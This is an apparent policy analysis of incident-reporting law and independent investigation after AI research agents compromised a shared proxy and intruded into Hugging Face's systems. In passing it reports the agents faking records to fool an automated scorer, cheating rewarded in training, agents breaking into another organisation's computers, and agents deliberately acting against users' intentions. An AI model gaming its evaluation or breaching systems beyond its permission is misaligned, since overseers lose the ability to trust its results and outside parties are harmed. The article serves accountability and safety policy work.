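OpenAI announced its part in the intrusion one day after finding evidence of it, and apparently no AI law required the announcement. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most advanced models, gives developers 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director in that office, told a hearing on 10 August that the intrusion "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local.

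Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, explain the problem. SB 53 lists four kinds of incident, and laws in New York and Illinois use the same definition. Three of the four require actual harm, ranging from bodily injury to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage. The fourth requires all of the following:

- The model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring.
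- This happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour.
- It shows that the risk of a catastrophe is materially higher.

Arnold and Llerena were unsure in July whether the agents had deceived OpenAI. Deception is now easier to show, because the reports of 26 August, published after Snow's testimony, described agents faking records to fool an automated scorer. The exam was also designed to provoke hacking, not deceit. The last condition is still the hardest to meet, because the intrusion injured nobody, which is far short of 50 deaths.

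A company needs to know a lot about an incident to apply this test, although the government is supposed to learn about incidents from these reports. Arnold and Llerena would instead base the duty on whether an event was unexpected, showed advanced capabilities in a dangerous field, or revealed a security failure. The July intrusion would qualify on all three grounds. So would some of the earlier warnings, but not all of those reports would have been due before the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI found the takeover of its proxy on 5 July, so a 15-day deadline would have let it wait until 20 July to report this, when the attack was already over. A report on the events of 26 May would have been due by 10 June, a month before the attack.

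According to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*, SB 53 also requires large developers to send the state a summary, normally every three months, of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. The requirement covers unreleased models. But according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, the bill set no particular standard for these assessments and only asked companies to explain whether and how they make them.

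*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, defends the general approach of SB 53. Companies understand their models best, so the law lets them design their own precautions and gives the state ways to check their claims. The report adds that California must make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents. The evidence from July suggests that the state does not yet receive enough.

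State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the law, thinks California should have adopted his earlier bill, SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024 (Pho (2026), in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). That bill would have required companies to report incidents within 72 hours. But it too applied only to incidents that demonstrably raised the risk of critical harm, so it might not have covered the intrusion either.

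OpenAI now wants a stronger law as well, although Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, notes that the company had opposed SB 53. The amendment quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* would require developers to monitor models in training or testing for conduct that could break through another company's security and compromise its confidential information. This closely matches what happened in July, but monitoring alone would not have been enough, since OpenAI's staff let the exam continue after an alert. The quoted wording also doesn't mention reporting the findings.

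There is no federal duty to report incidents involving internal models, according to IAPS's *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident*.

### Reporting duties in the European Union

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office without undue delay. The Act's definition of a serious incident includes serious harm to property but does not expressly mention breaking into a company's computers. A code of practice that OpenAI has signed sets a five-day deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches. OpenAI linked its models to the attack on 20 July, so its report would have been due by 25 July.

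It is doubtful whether these rules covered the unreleased research model, but GPT-5.6 Sol was already on sale. Such reports are confidential, so outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI filed one.

The code also covers causes, but Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) note in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* that its third draft asked for a "root cause analysis" without explaining how to do one. They propose looking for three kinds of cause. In the July case, the rewarded cheating in training would be a system factor, the unsolvable tasks and the shared proxy would be contextual factors, and the agents' mistaken belief about how OpenAI scored the exam would be a cognitive error. Investigators need activity logs, access to the system and its documentation, and details of the tools the agent used to test such explanations, so Ezell and colleagues want developers to keep this material and provide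 it on request.

### Who set the terms of the July inquiry

Forlini reports that OpenAI chose the outside investigators and limited them to events between 7 and 13 July. Those limits excluded the decisions of 26 May, 27 June and 5 July, which matter most for judging OpenAI's fault. Nguyen and colleagues add that the investigators did not assess how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, how good its own investigation was, or whether its planned repairs would be enough.

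Critics also object that the investigators depend on OpenAI's goodwill for access to any future incident. There is no evidence that this dependence changed their conclusions. But even if everyone acted honestly, a company that may be at fault should not decide which questions independent investigators can answer.

The three investigators also had less access than METR, where two of them work, had asked for. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* lists the access METR considers necessary. Investigators should be able to run the models involved, reproduce the behaviour, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar incidents. Ideally, they could also have a model retrained without some of that data to see whether its behaviour changes. In July, the three investigators received transcripts and spoke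 to staff, but could not run the research model.

METR has a stake in this proposal, since it would be an obvious candidate to carry out the investigations. But it also has evidence that they are needed, having published a report in May on 44 incidents in which agents from several companies deliberately acted against their users' intentions.

OpenAI's other reviews are less independent. The company's own Safety and Security Committee oversaw one, according to eWeek. CrowdStrike and other experts worked for OpenAI's outside lawyers. American companies often use this arrangement to argue that findings are legally privileged. Courts don't always accept this argument, and in 2020 a judge ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a similar report on a data breach.

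Official investigators can demand evidence. Nguyen and colleagues list inquiries by a Senate subcommittee, the Federal Trade Commission and several state attorneys general. But most of these bodies are looking for legal violations, so OpenAI has good reason to tell them as little as it can. The investigators may also never publish what they learn.

### The case for a standing investigator

Air accidents raise the same problem, because the airline and the manufacturer have the best evidence and the most to lose. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates them in the United States, is independent of the regulator and can compel companies to provide evidence. Companies help establish the facts but do not write the conclusions. It is safer for people to admit mistakes because the board looks for causes instead of assigning blame, and because nobody can use its final conclusions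 as evidence in a claim for damages.

A similar body for AI could have examined everything from the first warning in May to the last shutdown in July. It could have ordered OpenAI to preserve the research model for experiments and questioned the staff who let the exam continue. It could also have investigated Hugging Face and JFrog, which were both outside the scope of the July inquiry.

America tried something like this for computer security when it created the Cyber Safety Review Board in 2022. In 2024 the board concluded that Microsoft could have prevented a serious intrusion into its email service. But the board could not compel companies to give evidence, and the government dismissed its members in January 2025. A new body would need legal powers and more secure independence.

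An investigative body would also need staff who understand frontier models, most of whom work for the companies it would investigate. Its investigations could also be too slow. Air accident investigations often take a year or more, and in that time a developer may have replaced the model several times. It would help to publish the basic facts within a month, as the air accident board already does in its preliminary reports.

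Fortune estimates that the computing for OpenAI's investigation most likely cost around $7 million. At that price, ten investigations a year would cost $70 million, about half of the air accident board's annual budget. Lawmakers could require the developer whose model was involved to pay. The body could also start with a sample of the records and save full investigations for cases in which an agent entered, or nearly entered, another organisation's systems.
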